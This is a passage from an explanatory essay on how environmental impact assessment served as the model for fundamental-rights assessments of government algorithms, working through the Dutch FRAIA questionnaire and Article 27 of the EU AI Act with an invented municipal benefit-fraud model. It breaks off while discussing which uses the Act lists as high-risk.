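# Environmental impact assessment as a precedent for fundamental-rights assessment of government AI

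## How environmental impact assessment works and why AI policy borrowed it

Environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a procedure for studying and publishing the likely environmental effects of a project before a public authority approves it. Governments use it for roads, dams, mines, airports and power stations. The first national law to require it was the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Richard Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. Most countries now have a similar law.

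More recently, governments have begun to ask for similar assessments before a public body uses an algorithm on people, for example to pick out benefit claims for a fraud check. In 2021 the Dutch government published the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA; in Dutch, IAMA), a set of questions for officials to work through, and revised it in February 2026. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act places a similar duty on certain bodies that use high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in uses that the act lists as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights. Both instruments have a short record, while EIA's covers more than fifty years, much of it disappointing. The people who first proposed assessments for algorithms openly modelled them on EIA. Its failures may therefore show what will go wrong with assessments of algorithms, if the two cases are alike in the respects that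 matter.

### The problem NEPA addressed

In the 1960s the US federal government was building highways and dams and licensing nuclear plants, and each agency's mission was to complete its own kind of project. *National Environmental Policy Act*, the Clinton White House's review of the law's first 25 years, says agencies had no statutory authority to do anything else and so had "little incentive to consider the environmental consequences of their actions". A few had narrow duties to consider particular concerns, but no rule covered the whole government. At the time, the Bureau of Reclamation was proposing a dam on the Colorado River that would have flooded the Grand Canyon.

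Senator Henry Jackson introduced the bill in February 1969. It provided for research and a council of advisers to the president, but not for reviews of individual projects. The idea of reviewing projects came from Lynton Caldwell, an Indiana University professor who advised Jackson's committee. The Federal Highway Administration's *Addressing the Quiet Crisis*, a history of the law, reproduces Caldwell's testimony of 16 April 1969. Caldwell argued that a "mere statement of desirable outcomes" would not be enough, and that the law needed an "action-forcing mechanism" that would require agencies to include an evaluation of environmental effects in their proposals. Jackson's committee agreed, and wrote in its report that government often took irreversible actions "without adequate consideration of, or knowledge about, their impact on the environment".

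Hardly anyone else noticed the provision. Congress debated the new advisory body, the Council on Environmental Quality, and nobody in the White House saw how much the provision might matter. Senator Edmund Muskie came closer than most to seeing it when he told the Senate that the provision would put strong pressure on agencies such as the Bureau of Public Roads and the Atomic Energy Commission.

The provision became section 102 of NEPA. For any major federal action that significantly affects the environment, the responsible agency must produce a "detailed statement" of the action's effects, its unavoidable harms, the alternatives, and the resources it would irreversibly commit. This document is the environmental impact statement (EIS).

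### The steps of an assessment, for one road

Suppose a state highway department wants to build a four-lane bypass around a town, across a river and a wetland, and asks the Federal Highway Administration for money. The highway department is the proponent, the body that wants the project. American rules changed considerably in the 2020s, but the AI proposals copied the procedure below, and most other countries follow roughly the same order.

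In screening, the federal agency decides whether the project needs an assessment at all. *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution* (Froomkin, 2015) describes the sequence. The bypass falls under NEPA because it receives federal money, though a federal permit or a site on federal land would have the same effect. The agency first checks whether the road belongs to a "categorical exclusion", a class of activities it has already declared harmless. If it doesn't, the agency prepares a short environmental assessment, and the process ends there if the agency makes a "finding of no significant impact". Only a project with significant effects goes on to a full EIS. The large majority of projects never get that far, but a new road through a wetland probably would.

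Scoping determines what the study will cover. The agency publishes a notice and invites residents, other authorities and interest groups to say what worries them. A resident might point out that the route cuts a school off from half its pupils, which the engineers had not considered.

The next step is the baseline, which describes the place as it is now, including traffic on the existing road, noise at the nearest houses, water quality, and the birds in the wetland from season to season. Consultants often do this work, and they usually then predict how the new road would change each of these. They are estimating the difference between a future with the road and one without it, so they also have to forecast what would happen to the traffic and the wetland if nobody built anything.

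The EIS then has to compare alternatives and propose mitigation, or measures to reduce the harm. In *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing*, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst (2017) explains that federal regulations required the agency to "rigorously explore and objectively evaluate all reasonable alternatives", including taking no action. For the bypass, the alternatives might be building a northern route, widening the existing road, and leaving things as they are. Mitigation might mean noise barriers, or a longer bridge that leaves the wetland beneath it intact.

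The agency publishes a draft EIS for consultation that identifies its preferred option. Other agencies and the public comment on the draft, and the agency must respond in the final version to opposing views that the draft did not deal with properly.

The federal agency makes the decision. An agency official signs a public "record of decision", which gives the chosen option, the environmentally preferable option (possibly a different one) and the mitigation that the agency will carry out. Follow-up is the monitoring, evaluation and correction done after approval, including checks of whether the predictions came true. The regulations required a monitoring programme for the promised mitigation, but the Clinton White House conceded that agencies tended not to collect long-term data on their projects' actual effects.

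The federal agency always has the legal duty to produce the EIS, but it often does not write the document itself. Froomkin notes that some agencies have the private proponent write it, particularly where the agency only issues a licence, and then have to defend the result in court.

### A duty to study and publish

After completing the EIS, the agency may still choose the route through the wetland, even if the EIS shows that route to be the most harmful. NEPA requires the agency to investigate the effects and tell the public about them. The act also sets environmental goals, but by 1980 the Supreme Court had settled that courts would enforce only its procedural duties, and in 1989 the Court wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". As an extreme example, Froomkin writes that a plan to poison a neighbourhood could in theory have a valid EIS if the plan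 were perfectly described.

In theory, such a law protects a river because information and publicity change what agencies do. An agency that has to write about rivers must hire people who know about rivers, and those people then sit in its meetings. Publication gives residents, journalists and other agencies information they can use against a bad plan. Officials who expect this may change the plan before anyone complains. Bradley Karkkainen, an environmental lawyer on whom Selbst relies, argues that agencies design projects from the start to avoid embarrassing disclosures. If so, much of the benefit would never appear in an EIS, which makes the theory hard to test. How far EIA changes projects is disputed.

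NEPA relies on lawsuits more than its emphasis on information suggests. Opponents of the bypass can sue in federal court, arguing that the EIS is incomplete. If they win, the agency must redo it, which usually causes a long delay. Fear of delay gives a proponent good reason to be thorough, but also a reason to include everything, which is one source of the overlong, unreadable statements that NEPA's critics complain about. Anyone copying the law has to decide whether to let opponents sue, because without lawsuits nearly all the pressure has to come from publication.

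### How the model reached algorithms

According to the Clinton White House, NEPA had served as a model for more than 25 US states and nearly 90 countries by the mid-1990s. The European Community adopted its own directive in 1985, covering private projects as well as public ones. The EU consolidated that directive in 2011 and amended it in 2014.

The format also spread to other subjects, and its use for privacy led to its use for algorithms. Since 2002 US federal agencies have had to assess privacy impacts when they develop or buy information technology that holds personal data. These privacy impact assessments resemble NEPA's assessments partly in name only. Froomkin points out that nobody has a right to demand that even an inept one be corrected, or to hold up the project because of it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 introduced the data protection impact assessment (DPIA),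 which a body must carry out when its processing of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk.

Froomkin argued that mass surveillance resembles pollution because those who install cameras and sensors harm everyone who walks past. He therefore proposed that public and private bodies publish a "privacy impact notice" before they start surveillance, and face a lawsuit if the notice is incomplete. They would also have to report again at regular intervals, because surveillance technology changes quickly.

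Two years later, Selbst proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. Selbst argued that police departments were buying these tools without understanding them and had no incentive to find out whether they discriminated, a diagnosis close to the one behind NEPA. The federal regulations set six requirements for alternatives and mitigation in an EIS, and Selbst judged that five carried over directly. A police department would compare different data, different target variables (the quantity the software tries to predict) and the option of buying nothing, much as an EIS compares routes for a road. The sixth requirement, to consider alternatives outside the agency's own jurisdiction, did not fit because a police department normally decides about its software alone, whereas several agencies may control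 parts of one river basin. Selbst also wanted to go further than NEPA by letting judges review, within limits, the substance of the department's choice.

In April 2018, AI Now, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of AI, followed with a framework for public agencies in general. In the trade press, Route Fifty's *AI Experts Want Government Algorithms to Be Studied Like Environmental Hazards* (2018) described assessments that would "mimic" environmental impact reports. This was a fair description, since Reisman and colleagues, who wrote the framework, presented it as "similar to an environmental impact assessment". In the full text, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) cited NEPA as their example. They credited the EIS with making federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values and with informing the public, but admitted that it had not solved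 environmental degradation.

Under their proposal, an agency would first publish its definition of an "automated decision system" and disclose every such system it used or planned to use. The agency would itself assess each system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and work out how outside researchers could examine the system once it was running. For a new system, it would do all of this before deciding to acquire it. The public would then comment, and people who thought the assessment deficient could go to an oversight body or to court. The agency would renew the assessment on a schedule, perhaps every two years, with only a light update if nothing important had changed.

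Reisman and colleagues argued that the duty should apply however the agency acquired the system. Their example was New Orleans, where the data analysis company Palantir had given the police its platform for free, which made it less visible to the city council. After journalists exposed the arrangement in February 2018, the city let the contract lapse. They thought an assessment before deployment would have led to a more rigorous review and possibly an outright rejection. They contrasted their scheme with the DPIA, which does not have to be shared with the public and has no built-in review by outside researchers.

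Those who borrowed the model for AI policy mainly hoped to keep its timing and publicity. An agency would have to think before it committed itself, and outsiders would get information that did not otherwise exist. In a later article, from 2021, Selbst argued that an impact assessment is most useful when a project's effects are unknown and hard to measure, the people building it have the expertise to estimate them but too little incentive to do so, and the public has no other way of finding out. He thought that algorithms fitted this description exactly. This is a good argument for requiring some sort of assessment, but it leaves open whether the people with the expertise will write down what they find.

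Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, trace the interest in algorithmic impact assessments to Selbst's article and the AI Now framework. By the time they wrote, Canada required its government agencies to complete a checklist-style version, and a 2019 bill in the US Congress would have required assessments from companies with large numbers of users. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, lists environmental and data protection assessments as the origin of algorithmic ones.

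The proposals drew warnings from the start, some from the people making them. Reisman and colleagues feared that without oversight the assessment would become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget", so they added the right of challenge. Selbst listed long-standing complaints about NEPA, including that agencies avoid the full EIS too easily and that the document isn't updated as conditions change. The second problem could be even more serious for police software, because departments are likely to update their algorithms and a district's population can change faster than its landscape.

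*Assembling Accountability*, a report from the New York institute Data & Society, compares impact assessments in five fields and raises concerns about who does the assessing and what they measure. It argues that a body that examines itself and answers to nobody outside is not really accountable. It also distinguishes impacts from harms. If hiring software makes more mistakes about women than about men, the difference in error rates is an impact that an assessor can measure, while the harm is that a woman does not get the job. An assessment can record the impact but overlook the harm. It can also miss harms that involve no error, as when accurate facial recognition discourages people from joining a demonstration. Watkins and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the report, cite critics who saw impact assessments as a "mere veneer of accountability".

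Selbst also worried that reformers may get only one chance at legislation, so if they pass a weak assessment duty, they may not get a stronger law later.

### When a past failure predicts a new one

Many of these warnings are predictions that what went wrong with EIA will also go wrong with algorithms. A past failure supports such a prediction only if its cause is also present in the new setting.

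Froomkin reasoned in this way about privacy. He conceded that the usual criticisms of the EIS contain some truth, then asked which would carry over. Checking the effects of a road or factory, for example, requires measuring a physical process, possibly with expensive equipment. A surveillance system already records data, so checking how much it collects should be easy. If agencies neglected environmental monitoring because measurement was expensive, they should neglect it less for digital systems. But if they neglected it because they had no funding for it and faced no consequences for skipping it, easier measurement will make little difference.

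Five causes are the main suspects:

- Self-assessment. The proponent pays for the study or writes it, and has an interest in finding little harm.
- Sunk costs. Once an agency has put money into a project, Selbst argues, the question whether to go ahead becomes a question of how, and the option of no action gets short shrift.
- Vague duties. Words like "significant" and "reasonable" leave the proponent to judge how much work is enough, and give a court little to enforce.
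- No penalty for a wrong forecast. The legal scholar David Hodas considered it NEPA's fundamental flaw that nobody is responsible for substantive errors in an EIS.
- Money that ends at approval. The budget pays for a study because the project cannot proceed without one. After approval that reason is gone, and there may be no funds for anyone to go back and look.

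## How a fundamental-rights assessment of a government algorithm works

The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in 2021, the year the FRAIA first appeared. For more than a decade, the tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, often over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and demanded back all the benefits they had received. Many families fell deep into debt. The authority used a self-learning model to help choose which applications officials would check by hand, and the model gave applicants without Dutch nationality a higher risk score.

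The Ministry of the Interior commissioned Utrecht University to write the FRAIA. The current version, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), is meant to keep organisations from using an algorithm before anyone has properly examined the consequences. According to the government news item *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (Digital Government, 2026), the update draws on users' experience and brings the tool into line with the AI Act. The university simplified the questionnaire, moved the explanations into a separate guidance document and marked the questions that correspond to Article 27 of the Act. Organisations that completed the 2021 version do not have to redo the assessment.

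The questionnaire has five parts: why, what, how, human rights, and a closing part with the advice. In an invented example, a municipality pays social assistance to 10,000 households. Each year, its caseworkers use their own judgement to choose about 1,000 files to investigate, then request bank statements and sometimes visit the home. The municipality wants to buy a model that would score every file and choose the 1,000 instead.

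### The team and its meetings

The municipality needs at least a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer. Gerards and colleagues advise a group of four to seven people who meet in one room with a discussion leader. In the guidance document, *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026) add that the leader should have no stake in the case. They also want at least two people who understand the technology, so that the team does not rely on one person's account. In this case, a caseworker and someone from the software company would also be useful. Benefit recipients or an interest group may join the sessions or comment separately, but the team can go ahead without them.

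The suggested format takes five hours. The team spends two hours on the first two parts and two hours on the third part and the start of the fourth. The lawyer then does research, and the team covers the rest in a final hour. In the guidance, Gerards and colleagues suggest six hours, split into two three-hour sessions or three two-hour sessions, ideally a week or two apart.

These hours cover discussion only. Somebody must already have documented what the algorithm is for and how it works, or the team will soon get stuck. During the session, one person types each answer on a shared screen, and the group agrees on it before moving on. When nobody can answer a question, the team assigns it to someone as an action point. Members may copy text from existing documents after checking that it fits.

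### Why, what and how

The first part covers the reason for having an algorithm. The team describes the problem and sets a goal specific enough to check later, such as "finding 150 overpayments a year with the present number of investigators" rather than "fighting fraud". The team then lists up to six public values that the algorithm may serve and up to six that it may harm.

The assessment can end here if the AI Act prohibits the system, or if the algorithm intervenes in people's lives and no law clearly gives the municipality the task in question. The team also records who is responsible for developing, using and maintaining the model, and how the municipality would get rid of it. Gerards and colleagues include this exit strategy because an organisation can be so far into a project that stopping seems impossible, which is the problem of sunk costs that Selbst described. The FRAIA requires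 only an outline of the exit strategy.

The second part covers the model and its data. The team first establishes whether people wrote the rules or the computer learned them from examples, then looks for assumptions and bias. Here, the company trained its model on the municipality's past investigations, which caseworkers had opened because something looked suspicious, so the model has partly learned what caseworkers find suspicious. The model also uses gaps in a person's population register entry. These gaps are more common among people who have moved to the Netherlands from abroad, so they act as a proxy for origin even though the model isn't given their country of birth.

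The team must also decide which measure of quality matters and what score is good enough. Suppose the municipality tests the model on files that staff have checked in full, and scales the results up to all 10,000 households:

| | Born in the Netherlands | Born abroad | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Files with an overpayment | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Files the model selects | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
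| Overpayments found | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| False alarms | 440 | 360 | 800 |
| False alarms per 100 correct files | 5.7 | 18.8 | 8.3 |

The model handles 9,000 files correctly, selecting 200 and leaving 8,800 alone, which makes it 90% accurate. Accuracy matters less here than who is wrongly investigated and how often, since a model that never selected anybody would be 96% accurate. Four out of five investigations find nothing, and among people whose files are in order, those born abroad are more than three times as likely to be investigated as those born in the Netherlands.

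Gerards and colleagues also warn against relying on overall accuracy, and tell teams to consider each kind of error separately. They want this done before the system is used, because afterwards an official who sees only the selected files cannot know what the model has missed. Their table and their list use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite senses, so a team should state which error it means by each term.

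The third part covers how people will use the output. Gerards and colleagues assume that an algorithm causes no unwanted effects on its own, and that the harm comes from the decisions people attach to it. In the municipality's case, the harm depends largely on what happens after the algorithm selects someone. A person selected by mistake faces intrusion and worry even if payments continue during the investigation, and may fall behind on rent if they stop.

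The team records whether a caseworker can override the model's output, how recipients will learn about the model, where they can complain, and whether anyone might later use the scores for another purpose. It also records whether affected people have a say or can opt out, and how the municipality will monitor the model.

The assessment also covers side effects beyond the algorithm's own use. The guidance gives the example of cars that scan parked vehicles for unpaid parking. The scanning cars could not recognise a disabled person's parking card behind the windscreen, so municipalities set up databases in which cardholders had to register their number plates. Each municipality has its own database and rules, and a disabled driver who travels around the country now has to deal with all of them.

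### The rights test

Lawyers usually test an interference with a fundamental right in several steps. The interference must have a basis in law and a legitimate aim. It must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim, and necessary, meaning that no milder measure would achieve it. It must also be proportionate, meaning that the benefit to society justifies the loss to the people affected. The FRAIA covers the legal basis and the aim in its first part, suitability and necessity in its fourth, and proportionality in its last.

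The municipality's aim of recovering money that it should not have paid is legitimate, so the team moves on to the fourth part. It brainstorms which rights the model might affect, for better or worse, and keeps those on which the model would have a real effect. Gerards and colleagues have found that three are nearly always involved: equal treatment, the protection of personal data, and procedural rights, including good administration. As a rule of thumb, a team adds one or two more, and here the obvious addition is respect for private life and the home.

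The lawyer next looks for specific legislation or case law, because parliament or the courts may already have decided the matter. If they have, the team applies their answer, skips most of the test described below and goes straight to the closing part. This saves work, but the team may skip the question of whether the municipality could reach its goal without an algorithm, and the closing part returns to necessity only briefly.

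For the benefit model, the lawyer would start with discrimination. Dutch equal-treatment statutes do not always cover acts a government imposes on people, such as fines, but their ban on discrimination by race or ethnicity also covers social security. The gaps in the population register may amount to indirect discrimination of this kind. If the lawyer finds that the municipality would have to justify the difference, and that no court has ruled on a comparable model, the team then has to work through the open questions.

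It first rates how serious the interference is, based on how important the affected aspect of the right is and how severely the algorithm restricts it. In one example from the guidance, an algorithm uses data about people's sexual behaviour to decide who may give blood. The interference is serious because it touches on their identity and those rejected cannot donate at all. In another, an app recommends a quieter cycle route through town, which interferes only lightly because cyclists can ignore it. A small effect on a central aspect of a right, or a large effect on a minor one, will often count as medium. Unequal treatment on a protected ground such as sex or religion is nearly always serious, and profiling by race can almost never be justified. The municipality's model, with its uneven false alarms and its home visits, belongs in the serious category.

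The rating determines how strict the rest of the test is. If the interference is light, the team may accept considerable uncertainty about whether the algorithm works and need not search long for alternatives. If it is serious, the team needs thorough evidence that the algorithm works and that nothing milder would do. The officials who choose the rating are the ones who want the model, so they have a reason to call the interference medium rather than serious. Self-assessment is one of the suspected causes of failure in EIA, and its influence on the rating here is easy to overlook.

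To judge the model's suitability, the useful comparison is with the municipality's caseworkers, who choose the files to investigate today. The model finds 200 overpayments in 1,000 files. If the caseworkers find 120 in the same number, the model is an improvement. Comparing it with a random draw, which would find about 40, would overstate that improvement because the municipality does not currently choose files at random.

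An EIA would include this figure in its baseline. No question in the FRAIA requires a team to measure current practice, although Gerards and colleagues tell teams to include problems that existed before the algorithm. Caseworkers may single out people born abroad more often than the model does, and without measuring how often they do, a team can't tell whether the model would make discrimination worse.

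The model fails the necessity test. Suppose the company removes the register gaps from its inputs, and the new version finds 180 overpayments instead of 200. It produces 820 false alarms, slightly more than before, but the rate is now the same for both groups, about 8.5 per 100 correct files. Among people born abroad, false alarms drop from 360 to 164. The municipality might also compare its files with payroll records, or remind recipients to report changes in income. A seriously intrusive algorithm does not count as necessary when a realistic, milder alternative exists. The team has to stop and, in the FRAIA's phrase, go back to the drawing board.

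The team then weighs 180 overpayments and the cost of running the revised model against the burden on 820 households that must account for themselves although their files are in order. The municipality can reduce that burden by asking for an explanation in a letter first and visiting only if doubts remain. The team must judge whether that is enough. Gerards and colleagues concede that nobody can make such a choice in a wholly rational way, since cost savings and privacy have no common measure, and they name no ratio at which a model should be rejected. Two careful teams could therefore give opposite advice based on the same numbers.

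### The advice and the remaining risk

In the closing part, the team lists the interests on each side, how much they matter and how likely the algorithm is to serve them. It then writes advice on whether to use the algorithm and on what conditions, and must explain why the result strikes a reasonable balance. A separate list gives the risks that will remain after every planned measure is in place.

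The advice goes to the official or politician responsible for the policy, in this case perhaps an alderman. That person makes the decision and must knowingly accept or reject the remaining risks, including the 820 false alarms a year. Anyone with access to the completed form can later check why the municipality bought the model. No outside body has to receive or approve the form. As under NEPA, the organisation that wants the system makes the decision, but the FRAIA does not require it to publish the assessment or invite comments.

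### What Article 27 requires

Unlike the FRAIA, which is a tool, Article 27 of the AI Act is law. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, except those in critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water and electricity. It covers nearly every public body that deploys such a system, as well as private organisations that provide public services. Banks and insurers must also carry out the assessment when they use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

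The text of the article, available in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, sets out six required contents:

- the processes in which the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose
- the period and frequency of use
- the categories of people and groups that the use is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed
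- how the deployer will arrange human oversight, following the instructions for use
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints

The deployer must complete the assessment before first using the system. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. If the deployer considers during use that any of the six elements has changed or is out of date, it must update the information.

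After the assessment, the deployer reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the AI Act. The article does not require the deployer to wait for a reply. Deployers may be exempt from reporting when the authority has allowed a system onto the market under an emergency procedure, for instance for public security.

These requirements are much lighter than the FRAIA's. The FRAIA team would have had to stop at the necessity step with the original version of the benefit model, which produced 360 false alarms among people born abroad. If the model counts as high-risk, the municipality could fill in all six Article 27 items for that same version. It would name the group, describe the risk, promise that a caseworker will look at every selection, open a complaints desk, and start using the model. None of the items requires it to consider alternatives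 or decide whether the interference is justified. Equality and data protection law would still apply, so the model might well be illegal, but the municipality could complete the Article 27 assessment without finding out.

Much of the assessment may depend on a template questionnaire, including an automated tool, that the EU's AI Office must develop. Deployers have to submit the completed template with their notification. No template existed when Gerards and colleagues wrote their guidance, so they based the FRAIA's questions on the wording of the article. The article sets no deadline for the template, and civil-society groups still treated it as forthcoming in June 2026.

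### Referring to an existing DPIA

The municipality will probably need a DPIA as well, since it intends to profile people using sensitive details about their lives. The two assessments overlap. For example, both must describe the system and its purpose, and both deal with risks to the people concerned. In the 2024 wording of Article 27, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the rights assessment "shall complement" the DPIA where the DPIA already meets one of the article's obligations.

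*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that sentence in July 2026. A deployer may now refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA or copy them into the rights assessment, and the template must allow for this. The regulation's recitals explain many of its other changes but give no reason for this one.

In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other civil-society organisations warn that deployers could simply assert that the DPIA covers everything, and carry out only part of a rights assessment or none at all. They argue that a good DPIA should look at all fundamental rights, but that most organisations concentrate on data security. Some harms also have little to do with personal data, because they come from automation itself or from the design of a system. For example, the municipality might confirm in its DPIA that it stores bank statements safely and deletes them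 on time, but not count false alarms by country of birth.

The wording only partly supports this fear. A deployer may refer to the DPIA only for an obligation that the DPIA "already" meets, so a document about data security does not satisfy the duty to describe other harms. The old wording also allowed the two assessments to share work. The European Center for Not-for-profit Law (ECNL), which helped write the joint paper, had recommended such references in its own guide to these assessments. In *AI Omnibus* (2026), ECNL welcomed the fact that the assessment had survived attempts by parts of industry to remove it.

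In practice, the danger therefore depends on whether anyone checks the reference against the document it cites. ECNL points out that organisations do not publish their DPIAs, so an outsider could not follow such a reference. The FRAIA's guidance also lets teams refer to other documents, but only if the eventual readers can obtain them. Otherwise the team has to write the answer out in full.

### The steps side by side

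The table compares the procedure for the bypass with the two assessments of algorithms.

| EIA step | FRAIA, 2026 version | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | For algorithms with a possible medium to high impact on rights | For listed high-risk uses by public bodies and some private ones |
| Scoping with the public | Team chooses the rights to examine; outsiders optional | Deployer names affected groups; public input missing |
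| Baseline | Missing as a separate step | Missing |
| Prediction of effects | Errors, affected groups, seriousness of the interference | Specific risks of harm |
| Alternatives, including no action | Other algorithms and other policies, partly skippable | Missing |
| Mitigation | Changes to the algorithm or its use, action points | Human oversight, measures if risks materialise |
| Publication and comment | Optional | Missing; regulator receives the results |
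| Decision | Responsible official or politician decides and accepts remaining risks | Missing |
| Public record of the decision | Missing; internal record only | Missing |
| Follow-up | Plan for monitoring, complaints and exit | Update when the deployer considers it necessary |
| Lawsuit over a poor study | Missing | Missing from the article |

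## Which systems are assessed and which escape

An authority has to choose the few projects that need a long environmental study before anyone has studied them. It therefore relies on the information in the application, which is mostly the project's type, size and location.

The European EIA directive uses two lists to determine which projects need an assessment. Projects on the first list always need one, including airports with a runway of at least 2,100 metres, ordinary four-lane roads at least 10 kilometres long, and chicken farms with more than 85,000 places. For the smaller projects on the second list, each country may set its own thresholds, examine projects one by one, or do both. An authority that examines a single project considers its size, the sensitivity of the site and the probable effects, and must publish its reasons even when it decides that no assessment is needed.

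American agencies mainly list the kinds of project that are exempt from full assessment, using the categorical exclusions that Froomkin described. For a project in an excluded class, the agency only checks for unusual circumstances, such as a protected species on the site. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that about 95% of NEPA reviews were categorical exclusions, under 5% were short environmental assessments and under 1% were full statements. These were estimates, because most agencies did not count their exclusions.

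A figure below 1% may not be a problem, because most federal actions are routine, such as repairing a roof or renewing a permit, and nobody would learn much from a 400-page study of them. The share of projects that escape assessment is hard to interpret without knowing which projects they are.

### Staying under the line

Projects sized just below a threshold provide better evidence. Under India's 2006 rules, mining leases of less than five hectares did not need environmental clearance. In 2011, the state of Haryana put riverbed sand and gravel quarries up for auction in plots of no more than 4.5 hectares each. In 2012, the Supreme Court of India ordered in *Deepak Kumar v. State of Haryana* that leases under five hectares must have clearance too.

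Splitting a long project into sections can also let it escape assessment. Spain upgraded the railway between Valencia and Tarragona in sections and did not assess one stretch of about 13 kilometres. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against Spain in 2004, reasoning that a long-distance line could escape assessment altogether if the authorities looked at only one short section at a time.

A threshold can also fail when nobody is trying to get round it. Irish law required an assessment only for peat extraction of 50 hectares or more. In 1999 the Court of Justice noted that Ireland had not assessed a single peat project, although small operators with machines, each digging a modest area, were together steadily destroying bogs that mattered for conservation. The court held that a country may not set a threshold by size alone and ignore location and cumulative effect.

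In Haryana and Spain, the body that wanted the project also set its boundaries, knew the threshold for assessment, and saved time and money by staying below it. The Irish failure required only a rule that applied to each project separately. Both causes could also exist for algorithms, but few thresholds for algorithms are numerical. Officials have to decide whether something is an algorithm, whether it is AI, and whether it is used for a listed purpose. A proponent who wants to avoid an assessment therefore has more reason to describe the system differently than to make it smaller.

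### Recognising an algorithm

*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes guided trials of the FRAIA that the Dutch interior ministry paid for in 2023. Fifteen projects took part, from bodies including several municipalities, two provinces, the tax authority and the military police. The organisers had planned to work only with municipalities, but too few applied. They then opened the trials to other bodies and still struggled to fill the places.

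Some organisations that were keen to join could not find a suitable case because they didn't know whether a technology they used was an algorithm. Others knew they had one but could not tell in advance whether it affected a fundamental right. Several wrongly believed that the FRAIA was only for high-risk systems under the AI Act. These organisations had volunteered and had expert guidance. The problem is probably worse elsewhere, because an organisation that doesn't realise it has an algorithm would not have volunteered.

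All the participants wanted a quick scan to determine whether a full assessment was necessary. They valued the full process but thought it unworkable to repeat it for every algorithm that might turn out to be high-risk. One organisation suggested answering the human rights part first and stopping there if no right was at stake. Straatman and colleagues replied that the parts of the FRAIA depend on each other, so the human rights part alone cannot support a conclusion.

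The invented municipality from the previous section illustrates their point. In a quick scan, officials might check whether the benefit model uses data on ethnicity or country of birth, find that it doesn't, and stop there. The team discovered the discrimination only by working through the input data and noticing that gaps in the population register were a proxy for origin. A quick scan will tend to miss such indirect effects, which are also the ones officials are least likely to know about already.

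A scan limited to rights would also miss some ethical problems. In some pilots, the team found no interference with a fundamental right but did find ethical problems serious enough to raise with the people responsible for the system.

### When a calculation counts as AI

The FRAIA covers algorithms of any kind, including simple rules that an official wrote by hand, whereas Article 27 of the AI Act applies only to AI. The Act defines an AI system, in short, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

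A dispute about the Dutch probation service shows how hard this definition is to apply. The service uses several instruments to estimate whether a suspect or offender will commit another crime, and its advice to judges draws on the scores. In February 2026 the Inspectorate of Justice and Security found serious faults in one of them, OxRec, and concluded that it is an AI system. The Inspectorate decided that three similar instruments, used for men convicted of sexual offences, are not AI systems.

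*Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) examines the inspectorate's reasoning. OxRec's developers applied Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s, to data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners to work out how much weight to give factors such as age and earlier convictions. The inspectorate regarded this as machine learning because the weights came from examples whose outcome was known. It put the other three outside the Act because people had devised their scoring rules.

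Bijlsma and colleagues consider the first conclusion defensible but find the distinction unconvincing. The other instruments also rest on statistical research, and the exception for rules written by people seems to be meant for simple operations such as filtering a customer database. Complexity cannot settle the matter either. Spam filters often use a method about as simple as Cox regression, which computer scientists readily call machine learning, whereas a criminologist using something comparable would probably call it statistics.

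Both a wide and a narrow reading of "infers" in the Act cause problems. A wide reading would make the Act a law on statistics, covering a great deal of routine work in schools, banks and hospitals. Under a narrow reading, the Act would not cover a score that can affect whether someone goes to prison, even though it lists this use as high-risk. The European Commission's guidelines lean towards the wide reading, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it does, regulators in 27 countries may each interpret the word differently.

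This line is a problem for screening because it depends on how a score was made, while the person scored experiences only its use. Suppose the municipality drops its benefit model and an experienced caseworker draws up a points list instead: two points for a gap in the population register, one for a recent change of address, and an investigation for anyone with three. On the inspectorate's reasoning, the list is not AI, so Article 27 would not apply. If staff added up the points on paper, the list would not even be a machine-based system. Yet it could select many of the same people for the same home visit.

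The Dutch government's public Algorithm Register avoids this gap by having a category for "impactful algorithms" of any type. One entry is a decision tree, built from hand-written rules, that helps the health inspectorate choose which new care providers to look at first. The only impact assessment named in that entry is a data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

### Listed uses and preparatory work

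A system that is clearly AI is high-risk only if its use is on the Act's list. For benefits, the list covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. A supplier might argue that a model that only selects files for inspection does none of these things, because a caseworker decides about the benefit later. The argument is weak if inspections routinely lead to decisions to reclaim money, but the Act's wording does not rule it out.

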